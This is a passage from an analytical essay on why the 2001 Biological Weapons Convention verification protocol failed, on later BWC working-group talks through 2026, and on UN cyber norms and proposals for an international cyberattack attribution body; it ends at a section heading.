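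Each government would first declare its past weapons and defence programmes. Every year after that, it would list its larger biodefence sites, its highest-security laboratories, places that worked with listed germs and toxins, and some production plants. The lists would have been short. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, collect surveys in which Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total. A government that failed to submit its declaration could lose the right to see everyone else's.

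The new organisation would then choose some declared sites at random and visit them. The host would get 14 days' notice. A team of no more than four people would stay for no more than two days, could take no samples, and would see what the host chose to show. No country would receive more than seven such visits a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Pearson and colleagues assume 2,500 declared sites worldwide and calculate that teams would visit about 3.6 per cent of them each year. At that rate, teams would visit each site about once every 28 years on average.

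A separate procedure dealt with declarations that looked wrong or left something out. It began with written questions, moved on to a meeting and could end in a clarification visit, which Paris describes as voluntary. A government could also invite a team to help it carry out the protocol.

Any member could request an investigation of a serious suspicion. Investigators would carry out a field investigation after an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and a facility investigation at a site suspected of banned work. According to Zanders and colleagues, negotiators never fully settled how fast investigators could arrive, how much they could see, or how the organisation's council could stop them.

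The draft protected secrets partly through managed access, rules that let inspectors check a claim while the host shields unrelated information. For instance, a company with some warning could rearrange equipment that would reveal how it made a product. Paris reports that researchers were also working on ways to scramble secret DNA sequences while letting inspectors test for dangerous agents. The host had even more control on random visits. Rosenberg attributes that control, and the ban on sampling, to American demands.

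### Practice visits

Governments tested the visits before the draft was finished. Pearson and colleagues list eleven trials reported between 1996 and 2000, and Rosenberg counts twelve. Britain and Brazil reported jointly on a trial at a vaccine and serum plant, and Iran reported on a trial at another such plant. Austria, Germany, Switzerland and the Nordic countries used drug factories or other industrial plants. Spain and Australia each opened a biodefence facility. Half of Rosenberg's twelve trials involved more than one country or had foreign observers.

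All twelve reports concluded that such visits would increase confidence in compliance and that the host could protect confidential information. The reports are fairly good evidence that hosts can protect secrets, because the companies and laboratories had real ones to keep. They are much weaker evidence that visitors would detect violations, because governments volunteered the sites and neither Rosenberg nor Pearson and colleagues describe a trial in which the host hid something for the visitors to find. Most of the governments also supported the protocol, so they had some reason to report success.

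The United States submitted no official trial. Rosenberg thought further American trials might reassure the companies and agencies that feared visits, but she did not accept the lack of trials as a reason to reject the draft.

### Whether visits would have found anything

On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft, "even with changes". *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (International Information Programs, 2001) reproduces his speech in full. He argued that the protocol's risks outweighed its benefits, because visits would expose biodefence work and company secrets without uncovering a hidden weapons programme.

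Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities relevant to the convention, and that they often opened, closed or moved. Plants that make the ingredients for chemical weapons are few and recognisable, he said, so an undeclared one raises suspicion at once. Nobody could draw up a comparable list of biological facilities, so the draft protocol would cover an almost random selection of them. Teams would then visit a random selection of those, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, redrafting the protocol could not fix the problem, because it lay in the technology.

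Pearson and colleagues, three academics in Britain who had long supported the protocol, reply that the negotiators chose the laboratories that would be most useful to a weapons maker and never tried to list every capable one. The chemical treaty is also less thorough than Mahley implied. It exempts plants that handle less than certain quantities, and in 2000 its inspectors planned to visit only six of roughly 5,500 sites in its largest category.

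Their more important reply, which Rosenberg also makes, is that Mahley held the protocol to a standard it was never meant to meet. The protocol's purpose was to deter cheating and clear up doubts. The negotiators' 1994 instructions did not mention uncovering secret programmes and, as Dando and Whitby (2025) recall, called for measures that were "as non-intrusive as possible". Rosenberg, writing shortly before Mahley's speech and after an American policy review had recommended rejecting the draft, says the protocol was "not designed to find the smoking gun". It would raise or remove suspicions, and intelligence agencies could then concentrate on the sites that still looked wrong. Mahley had made a similar point to Congress in September 2000, when he testified that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the convention effectively verifiable, but that more openness could "complicate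 the efforts of countries to cheat".

Rosenberg's account of how deterrence would work comes from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. A government that wanted biological weapons would prefer to make them in an ordinary commercial plant, which gives it a reason to buy the equipment and hire the staff. If it had to declare the plant, visitors might notice something suspicious, so it would probably move the work to a secret site, which is harder to supply and to explain. If another country's intelligence service then found the site, the missing declaration would be a reason to investigate.

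This account is sensible, but the draft supported only part of it. A cheater at a declared plant could have expected to wait decades for a visit, would have had two weeks to clean up before it, and would have faced no sampling. The draft posed a more serious threat to undeclared sites, but only to those that the rules required governments to declare. Mahley rightly complained that the exemptions would let a government hide weapons work in places it had no duty to declare. But Rosenberg points out that the United States had insisted on exempting many biodefence sites, and in 2001 had opposed declaring any production plants except vaccine plants.

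Mahley's claim that even the most intrusive inspections would reveal nothing useful is harder to defend. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s found that the government had bought large supplies of nutrients for growing microbes, and they suspected a weapons programme before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and confirmed it. The inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, and they still needed a defector for proof. But they had found the right question to ask, which is what Rosenberg hoped the protocol would help inspectors do.

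She also thinks a challenge would have been politically possible in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government would have had to admit investigators or openly refuse. She suggests the attention might have slowed the later growth of its weapons programme, though the government might equally have refused and carried on.

### What visits would have exposed

Mahley argued that the United States, which had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, had the most to lose. A detailed account of a country's defences also shows an attacker which threats it cannot stop. Mahley thought the draft already gave biodefence too little protection, and that declaring all biodefence work would make the risk "truly unbearable".

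Pearson and colleagues reply that countries would not have had to reveal vulnerabilities or secret information in their declarations, and that other countries with biodefence programmes were content with the rules. They add that the United States already published more about its programme than any other country.

Zanders and colleagues report that the United States was also running secret biodefence projects, whose legality under the convention they call questionable. They say another reason it rejected the draft was that it did not want to open these projects to international scrutiny. American officials may therefore have feared that other governments might call some of the work a violation, as well as fearing the loss of defence secrets. The secret projects also point to a weakness in Vaynman and Volpe's grades, which count biodefence as part of biotechnology's civilian integration. Their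 theory correctly predicts that inspections would have serious drawbacks for the states inspected, but the low military grade obscures one of the main reasons.

Mahley also worried about trade secrets. A factory's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, he said, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal why the factory is more efficient than its rivals. A company that hid this information might look guilty. Competitors or hostile governments could then make false accusations, which the company could disprove only by giving up its secrets.

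The draft's defenders had several answers:

- The host controlled what visitors saw, and the ban on sampling protected the microbial strains that companies guard most closely.
- Seven visits a year was very few next to the roughly 22,000 inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carried out annually.
- Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could already enter many of the same factories, since that treaty covers toxins and the chemical processes that make most medicines.
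- Mahley himself had testified in September 2000 that chemical inspections had not cost American companies or the Pentagon any sensitive information, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection for biology.

The comparison with the FDA is the least convincing of these. The 22,000 inspections cover every kind of firm the agency regulates, and FDA inspectors answer to the American government. Rosenberg notes that foreign regulators also inspect American factories, but companies admit them in return for the right to sell in their countries, and a protocol visit would not have given companies access to a new market.

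Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, objected to the inspectors' possible nationalities, telling CNN that the draft would allow "Libyan and Iraqi inspectors to start poking around American pharmaceutical companies". Pearson and colleagues call this false, because the teams would work for the new organisation, not their own governments. They read the draft correctly, but their point might not have reassured an American company, because the CIA had recently shown in Iraq that a government could penetrate an international inspection team.

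Visits to a biological site can reveal both too little and too much, as the Americans complained, though the complaint sounds odd and Pearson and colleagues call it illogical. A competitor can learn something from the size and layout of a room full of fermenters, while an inspector looking at the same room cannot tell what its owners intend. Mahley's case was weaker on how much would leak. The practice visits and the chemical inspections both suggested that hosts could keep their secrets, and he offered no example of a secret that had leaked.

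### The drug companies

According to Paris, American biotechnology and drug companies protested more loudly than anyone else in the country about the danger to confidential information. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this opposition contributed heavily to the protocol's failure. Biotechnology was changing quickly, and a company could lose years of research if a rival learned about a new process early.

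Rosenberg blames the government more than the companies. She accuses American officials of encouraging the industry's complaints and using them to hide concerns they did not want to state. European drug companies, often branches of the same multinationals, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. By the summer of 2001 the American trade associations were avoiding any position on the draft, which she says already met their essential demands. Industry representatives had even written an article with the Federation of American Scientists proposing further safeguards that Congress could add when it put the protocol into American law.

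Rosenberg does not show what officials were thinking, and she was arguing for the protocol. Still, the European companies had similar secrets and did not try to stop the draft, which counts against the view that trade secrets made inspection impossible. The American companies' protests probably helped to make the draft's visits weak. It is less clear that they caused its rejection, since their main associations were not publicly asking for it and the government had its own objections.

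### Whether a weak check is better than none

Mahley concluded that nobody could turn the draft into an instrument "whose utility outweighs its risk". The American policy review behind his speech had reportedly found 38 substantive problems, but the government did not publish the details, so outsiders could not check how it had weighed them.

Pearson and colleagues think the United States should have compared the draft with the convention as it stood, not with perfect verification. Under the convention alone, governments exchange voluntary declarations, which are often missing and otherwise patchy. A government that suspects another has to rely on press reports and intelligence, and intelligence agencies tend to assume the worst. Pearson and colleagues cite research which found that, before 1945, mistaken beliefs about foreign programmes had led some countries to start their own. The protocol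 could have been useful even without catching any cheaters if it had cleared innocent countries of suspicion.

The American ambassador in London, William Farish, replied to the draft's supporters in a letter to *The Independent*, arguing that the protocol would make the world more dangerous by giving people "a false sense of security". This would be a serious problem if governments took an uneventful two-day visit as proof of innocence and stopped looking. Pearson and colleagues expect that they would keep looking, because signing the protocol would not change any country's intelligence priorities. Farish's objection also applies to the convention itself, which involves even less checking than the protocol. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built weapons for two decades, and Vaynman and Volpe wonder whether no treaty at all might have been better. But the United States did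 not draw that conclusion in 2001, when Mahley told the negotiators that his government fully supported the convention.

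## Rival aims in one negotiation: how the biological weapons talks collapsed

The United States objected to the 2001 draft mostly because of its inspection provisions, but governments had also brought other aims to the talks. Developing countries wanted technical aid and an end to export controls, and Russia wanted to define more narrowly what the convention banned. The talks worked by consensus, so any government could block agreement.

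### When linking issues helps

Issue linkage means tying agreement on one matter to concessions on another. It can make a deal possible when each side cares most about something different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspections are worth 3 to a group of rich countries and -1 to a group of poorer ones, while technical aid is worth -1 to the rich countries and 3 to the poorer ones. If decisions require consensus, each proposal fails on its own because one group would be worse off. Adopted together, they leave both groups better off by 2. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a bargain of this sort, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and are promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

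Linkage can also stop an agreement that would have passed by itself. Suppose instead that inspections are worth 3 to the rich countries and 1 to the poorer ones, but the poorer ones hold out for an end to export controls, which would mean a loss of 4 for the rich countries. The rich countries refuse, and neither group gets the inspections it wanted. Holding out can still make sense for a government that expects the others to give way, and when decisions require consensus, every government can try it.

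Some demands are impossible to trade, because granting them would undo what the other side hopes to gain. For example, inspectors who check compliance with a ban are of little use to a government that must accept a looser ban to get them.

### Four tasks in one mandate

At the convention's 1991 review conference, several governments wanted to start negotiating compliance measures. The United States blocked negotiations, arguing that no international body could verify compliance with the convention. It agreed only to an expert group, which met in 1992 and 1993. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, calls the group's results "vague and inconclusive", while Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, stresses its finding that some combinations of measures would help.

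Kenneth Ward and Jonathan Tucker both matter to the dispute over who was to blame. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001. Tucker, an American weapons specialist, reviewed a history of the talks by Jez Littlewood, who had worked for their secretariat in Geneva.

The Clinton administration shared these doubts but was willing to negotiate for the sake of openness. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to every member of the convention, to negotiate a legally binding text. The United States insisted that negotiators avoid the word "verification", according to Tucker. The group's mandate had four parts.

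| Part of the mandate | Where it came from | What its supporters wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to promote compliance | Western states, including Japan and Australia | Declarations, visits and investigations |
| Confidence-building and transparency | Earlier review conferences | A stronger version of the existing voluntary exchange of information |
| Definitions and objective criteria | Russia | Fixed meanings for the convention's terms, and threshold quantities |
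| Measures to carry out Article X | The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries that worked with China | Technical aid, and limits on export controls |

When the talks began in 1995, Russia proposed definitions for more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention simply because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed threshold quantities of germs and toxins, below which a laboratory would count as compliant. A laboratory could then have kept a small culture for a weapon, which the convention forbids, without facing a challenge.

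Russia first wanted investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto. It later suggested a long review by experts and member states that would have excluded evidence from defectors, although defectors had exposed the Soviet weapons programme. It also opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks, such as the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Ward suspects that Russia was protecting an active weapons programme, but he infers this largely from its negotiating positions, which are not proof by themselves. A government with nothing to hide might want clear definitions, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason for excluding defectors' evidence.

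The developing countries based their case on Article X, in which members promise the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment, materials and technology for peaceful purposes. Under Article III, members also promise not to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Western governments keep that promise through national export controls, which they coordinate in an informal club called the Australia Group. Countries whose orders they refused saw the controls as discrimination and a breach of Article X.

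Some of the Article X demands were open to compromise. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted money for laboratories and vaccine plants, visits by technical advisers, and a "Cooperation Committee" to oversee the aid. Western states rejected a legal duty to pay for buildings but accepted the committee in principle. A demand from 1999 went further. Technical visits requested beyond the planned number would replace random visits to declared sites, so a year with many requests might have no random visits.

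The export demands left much less room for compromise. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the design of a scheme under which an exporter would have to license a sale once the buyer's government promised that the goods were for permitted purposes. If the exporter refused, the buyer could appeal to a panel of experts, whose majority ruling would be binding. According to Ward, the exporter could win only by showing that the buyer was doing banned work, which would mean revealing secret intelligence and how it had obtained it. The scheme would also have required members to "invalidate" existing arrangements such as the Australia Group.

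Ward calls the mandate's last two parts "Trojan horses". The description fits Russia's definitions better than it fits Article X, which had been in the convention since 1972 and promised the technology that countries were asking for. A buyer with no weapons programme is worse off when an exporter turns it down. Western governments could offer aid and a committee in return for inspections, but giving up export controls would have made it easier to build the weapons that the protocol was meant to deter.

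The Western states were also divided. The European Union wanted a large organisation modelled on the one for chemical weapons, while some American officials wanted limited declarations and a small staff. Agencies in Washington fought over this from 1995 to 2000. Ward admits that the quarrel deprived the talks of American leadership and kept Western governments from jointly resisting the other blocs.

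### From the chairman's text to the suspended conference

By 2001 the negotiators had a "rolling text", a working draft with square brackets around the disputed passages. On 30 March the chairman, Tibor Tóth, issued a 200-page compromise draft meant to force a decision. It favoured the Western half of the mandate. Its definitions of a biological weapon and of peaceful purposes only repeated the convention's words, and it left out the most radical export demands.

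The objections came within weeks. Russia complained about the definitions and, with China, wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks from the text. Iran said there would be no protocol unless the text settled the question of exports. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. On 4 May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text, which would have reopened every issue Tóth had tried to settle.

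Delegations nevertheless took up the chairman's text again in July. None endorsed all of it, but none rejected it, and it became the basis for the final phase of the talks, according to Tucker's account of Littlewood's book. Twenty-eight states asked for 87 changes, some of which contradicted each other.

Mahley, the American delegate, rejected the text outright on 25 July. He objected to inspection and also complained that other countries were using the talks to undermine export controls. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official in Geneva who said that the United States was the only country not supporting the protocol. Most of the others were unwilling to go on without the United States. The delegates spent the remaining weeks on a report of the group's work since 1996, but could not finish it because they disagreed about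 whether to blame the United States, even indirectly.

The convention's next review conference opened in November 2001. On its last day, 7 December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year to avoid outright failure. When it resumed in November 2002, governments agreed only to hold annual meetings about voluntary national measures, such as laboratory security and codes of conduct for scientists. The Ad Hoc Group kept its mandate but stopped meeting.

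### The mandate or Washington

Ward argues that the 1994 mandate had doomed the talks. In his view, they could have ended only with Western governments either accepting Russian and Non-Aligned demands that damaged the convention or walking out. The United States walked out first, which gave everyone else a scapegoat.

He was defending the record of a government he had served, and he left the delegation before Tóth issued the chairman's text. But his evidence for the spring of 2001 comes largely from official statements and working papers, so it does not depend on his memory. Littlewood, who attended the sessions until August 2001, agrees that the draft "was not a done deal waiting for U.S. approval", but still calls the United States "the principal cause" of the failure.

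If Ward is right, the deadlock should have been visible before July 2001, and later talks with the same mixture of aims should stall on the same issues even when the United States is more willing. If the United States was instead the main obstacle, the other governments should have been close to a deal, and later talks should progress when American policy softens.

The statements of April and May support Ward, though less firmly than he thinks. By his own account, China and some Non-Aligned states had also attacked the chairman's texts in the chemical weapons and test-ban talks, then settled in return for further concessions. Ward replies that the dissatisfaction in 2001 was wider and more intense. He may be right, but a government that is ready to settle still has reason to threaten refusal just before the end, so the threats are weak evidence of what it would finally have accepted. Because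 Mahley rejected the text first, Iran and Pakistan never had to show whether they would carry out their threats.

Both accounts can explain why the other governments failed to carry on without the United States. Ward's account is that they had no agreement to complete. Littlewood thinks that China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia condemned the Americans in public but were privately glad to escape inspection.

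The Europeans and others who wanted a protocol could not adopt one in the Ad Hoc Group over an American objection. They could have tried to bypass the group, much as supporters of the test-ban treaty took their text to the General Assembly in 1996. But such a protocol would have bound only the countries that joined. The United States would have stayed out, and Russia and China might well have done the same, leaving inspectors to visit mainly countries that nobody suspected. American participation was therefore close to necessary for a useful protocol, though not necessarily sufficient.

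Tucker makes the stronger claim that the protocol's opponents could not have blocked it outright if the Bush administration had supported it. Under the consensus rule a single objection would have been enough, so he presumably means that few governments would have wanted to be seen blocking it. The American change of policy before the 1994 conference had isolated China, India, Iran and Russia in this way, and they let the negotiation begin. But Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement had demanded and got their own parts of the mandate in return.

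Two American officials, each with a record to defend, disagreed about whether Clinton's administration would have rejected the protocol as Bush's did. Secretary of State Colin Powell said it probably would have. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council staff, answered that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

Ward shows that an agreement in August 2001 was unlikely, but not that failure was inevitable. He leaves out the possibility that governments would have adopted something close to Tóth's text after a few more concessions on aid. That protocol would have been weak, but it need not have harmed the convention. The United States ended that possibility by refusing to consider any changes. And if disunity in Washington had weakened the Western side for five years, as Ward says, the United States had already made agreement less likely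 before Mahley spoke.

### The return of verification

For two decades the convention's members mostly avoided the subject of verification. In 2006 they created a three-person Implementation Support Unit in Geneva to organise meetings and collect the voluntary declarations. The unit has no power to inspect anything or judge whether a declaration is true.

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda by setting up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group has seven topics, including compliance, scientific advice and cooperation under Article X, and it too works by consensus. The conference gave it 60 working days over four years and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. Its seventh session closed that December without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

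On 23 September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw a change of tone from a government that had given vague answers on verification for decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised other governments to worry less about the technical details and more about keeping Trump interested.

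He also suggested a new form of linkage, in which the United States could supply AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for preparing their declarations. The recipients would get some of the cooperation that Article X promises, and the United States would gain a market for its technology. This trade would be helpful, though it would not produce inspections.

Very little followed the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that the United States published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session. Instead, it held a lunchtime event on 15 December, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI, including helping governments fill in their declarations, flagging risky research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI. When the group's August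 2026 session opened, the only working paper before it was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

Software might help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers or trade records. But someone would still have to get reliable information from inside laboratories and factories, which would require the kind of access agreement that governments failed to reach in 2001.

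### The working group's last days

By February 2026 the delegations agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a further working group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records an American proposal to confine the group to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Other delegations wanted verification to apply to the whole convention, and some meant to include Article X. The delegations also argued over whether every verification measure must be legally binding.

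The rest of the package is linked in the same way. The draft would create two permanent mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation and assistance. Some delegates see them as a pair that needs equal prominence, and negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other. Pairing them has probably helped so far, because it gives governments that care about only one mechanism a reason to support both.

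CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft by the end of the August session. Governments could still withdraw that agreement, because they accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole draft. On the session's first day, several delegations refused to confirm passages they had already agreed in informal meetings.

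Export controls were still among the hardest subjects. India and Norway brokered a paragraph on transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier review conferences had said, but part of it remained in dispute. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the same split between states that want easier access to technology and those that want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Delegates also had to decide how far the new mechanisms would require consensus and how much power to give the annual meeting of members.

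If Ward is right, the quarrel over exports should have outlasted the Bush administration, and it has lasted 25 years. Recent obstruction has also come from elsewhere. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting in December 2025, and according to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned the wording on legally binding verification and opposed language that would let bodies such as the European Union, which is not a member of the convention, pay into the cooperation fund.

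The tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the session in a video message that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). That would not change soon even if the session agreed on the whole draft, which offers only another round of talks on verification. If the 2027 review conference cannot put the group's decisions into effect directly, some of them may have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

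Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another treaty would serve better. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is an obvious candidate. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could demand a cooperation mechanism in return for scientific advice or investigations. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so a government could build a secret stockpile without breaking it.

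## Rules with no one to judge breaches: the UN cyber norms

When a treaty bans only the use of a weapon, as the Geneva Protocol does, inspectors have no stockpiles to look for, but someone still has to establish who carried out an attack. The cyber norms that governments have agreed at the UN raise the same problem. They discourage certain acts, such as damaging another country's power grid, but allow every country to own the tools. A ban on the tools would be very hard to check, because code that steals files looks much like code that does ordinary work.

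### Finding out who did it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an act, in this case a cyberattack whose damage is already known. An inspection instead establishes what is at a known site, and it requires the suspected state to let inspectors in. Attribution can go ahead without the suspect's consent, since much of the evidence is on the victim's own computers.

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study for the American think tank RAND, distinguishes between finding the machines behind an attack, the person who used them and the party ultimately responsible. Finding the machines may not identify the hacker, because attackers often work through computers that belong to innocent people. Even when investigators identify the hacker, they may not know whether a government ordered the attack, encouraged it or knowingly let it happen.

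Some of the evidence about who carried out a cyberattack is technical. The software that thieves used against Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 contained the misspelling "fandation" for "foundation", and the same mistake in another attack would suggest that the same people wrote the software. Timestamps in the files can show what hours an attacker works. Because hackers reuse code and servers, investigators follow a group for years and compare its attacks. They also consider who stood to gain and who had the necessary knowledge. A few governments can also use intercepted messages and informants.

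Attackers can fake much of this. In April 2015 hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Islamic State had an obvious motive, and most people believed it was responsible. By June the American security company FireEye had traced the attack to hackers linked to the Russian government. Davis and colleagues warn that if investigators came to treat one kind of clue as decisive, skilled attackers would concentrate on forging it.

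Secret intelligence can be more convincing, but a government that publishes it may lose the source. After hackers stole and leaked files from the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea but said it could not share all its evidence. Many specialists were unconvinced. Over a year later, a group of private companies published technical evidence linking the attack to a known hacking group, but did not name a government.

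In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the trade-off between transparency and security falls on the inspected state, which risks its secrets by proving its innocence. When one state attributes a cyberattack to another, the accuser takes that risk instead, because the accused can study the proof and learn how it was caught.

Victims have other reasons to stay silent. *From Articulation to Implementation*, a Microsoft paper by Charney, English and colleagues (2016), points out that a government may want to keep watching an intruder who does not know it has been detected, or may not want a minor theft to disrupt other negotiations. A company may have the attacking government as a customer. Davis and colleagues note that once a government names a culprit, people expect it to respond. The theft of 21.5 million personnel records from a US federal agency was discovered in 2015. The press widely blamed China,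 but by 2017 the United States had still not formally accused it. According to *Cyber Attrition*, the Chinese government said the speculation was neither "responsible nor scientific".

### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia first brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 1998. *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (Henriksen, 2019) describes the small expert groups that followed, each made up of officials from selected countries. The first, with 15 members, began in 2004 and could not agree on a report. Cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 made governments more worried about conflict online. A second group agreed on a short report in 2010 that did little more than recommend further talks. In 2013 a third group agreed, despite China's earlier hesitation, that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to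 what states do in cyberspace.

The fourth group agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015. Segal, in *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock*, lists four that the United States had promoted for peacetime:

- States should not interfere with each other's critical infrastructure.
- They should not target the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks.
- They should help other countries investigate attacks.
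- They are responsible for actions that originate from their territory.

The 2015 report also called for protecting technology supply chains and handling software flaws responsibly. Because it did not prohibit espionage, much of what governments accuse each other of, including the theft of the American personnel records, breaks none of the norms.

The experts created no body to investigate breaches, and the need for one soon became clear. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia before the country's energy ministry had even set up a commission to investigate. Private companies thought the attackers might be criminals or working for a state. A power grid is critical infrastructure, but Ukraine had nowhere to take its evidence for a ruling.

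The 2015 report was also vague where the experts disagreed. Western governments wanted to mention the right of self-defence and others refused, so the experts wrote that the UN Charter "applies in its entirety", which includes that right without naming it. Similarly, they listed some principles of the laws of war without naming that body of law. *Back to Square One*, a commentary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, suggests that this wording helped the group to agree.

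### The breakdown of 2017

A fifth group, now with 25 countries, tried to state more explicitly how the law applies, but it broke up in June 2017 without a report. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identifies three disputed additions. The first concerned countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The usual example is hacking back into the computers behind an attack. The second concerned self-defence, which permits force in response to an armed attack. The third concerned international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight once a war has begun.

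Western governments regarded all three as existing law and wanted the report to say so. Michelle Markoff, the American official in the talks, argued that a report without them would not deter attackers or make clear to other countries that a victim's response has legal limits.

Cuba published its objections, and Russia and China reportedly shared them. The Cuban representative feared that some governments wanted to "convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations". He argued that they could call a malicious hack an armed attack and then use it to justify sanctions or military action. According to CCDCOE, Russian envoy Andrei Krutskikh said states needed a reliable way to identify who was behind an attack before they adopted permissive rules on striking back.

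Just Security replies that Krutskikh confuses a problem of fact with a question of law. A state may act in self-defence only if a reasonable state would have done so on the same evidence. The rule for countermeasures is stricter, since a state that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law even if its mistake was reasonable.

This is a good legal answer, but it is less reassuring in practice. A state faces consequences for such a mistake only if someone can show it made one, and the evidence may be in that state's own secret files. Just Security acknowledges that countries such as Cuba lack the means to attribute attacks reliably. They would have just as much trouble checking an accusation against themselves.

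The objectors may also have had reasons they did not give. The United States had recently accused Russia of hacking the Democratic Party during the 2016 election, and Segal thinks Moscow would not have wanted to discuss countermeasures that might cover American reprisals. According to CCDCOE, Krutskikh undercut his own position by also arguing that states should treat cyberattacks as armed attacks, which would make self-defence easier to invoke. Henriksen finds Cuba's objection to self-defence hard to accept after the 2015 report, though he thinks the worry about militarisation has some basis because many armed forces now have cyber units. He thinks the dispute was at least as much about strategy and ideology as about law.

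The governments that blocked the report feared that the right of self-defence would be abused, but blocking it left that right in place without an agreed statement of its limits.

### Plans for an attribution body

A trusted international body to attribute cyberattacks would have answered Krutskikh's stated objection, and people outside government had already proposed several. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, suggested one in 2014. In June 2016, Microsoft proposed one modelled on the IAEA. It then paid for the RAND study, which proposed a "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium" with no government members. Microsoft's later policy paper, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, also favoured a non-governmental body.

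| | Microsoft's 2016 plan | RAND's Consortium | Microsoft's later plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations | Mainly forensic experts, drawing on technology companies |
| Role of governments | Would supply experts, including some from all five permanent members of the Security Council | No membership, but could volunteer information | Would help when needed, with no veto over reports |
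| Cases | Serious attacks, at first under only a few norms | Major attacks that victims submit | State-backed attacks on critical infrastructure, the world economy or the core of the internet |
| Publication | Findings in some cases, under agreed criteria | All findings, with evidence and a level of confidence | Data and findings, after peer review |

The Consortium would begin work when a victim requested it. Its members would vote on whether to take the case, and a minority might be enough, just as the US Supreme Court hears an appeal if four of its nine justices agree to. The victim would then give a small team access to its network under a confidentiality agreement. Members would analyse the evidence separately so that companies did not have to show their methods to competitors, and other members would look for faults in the result. The parties concerned could respond before publication.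 If the members still disagreed, the Consortium would publish majority and minority opinions. It would not recommend punishment.

Davis and colleagues had three reasons for keeping governments out of the Consortium. Governments often rely on evidence they will not publish, they would try to shape findings to suit their interests, and they would steer the Consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. A body without governments also needs no treaty. But it would lack access to government intelligence, which Davis and colleagues call a key weakness. If evidence from outside government was not enough, the Consortium could only announce that it needed a government's help.

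Replacing governments with companies would not have made the body neutral. Journalists had accused Kaspersky, a Russian security company, of ignoring suspected Russian attacks, and the CIA's investment fund had helped to finance FireEye. Davis and colleagues suggested including Kaspersky, the American company CrowdStrike and China's Huawei, hoping that a wide enough mixture would stop any one country from controlling the findings. This might work for technical analysis, but it is harder to imagine Washington accepting a verdict that Huawei had helped to write, or Beijing accepting one that involved CrowdStrike.

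### Why the major powers did not adopt one

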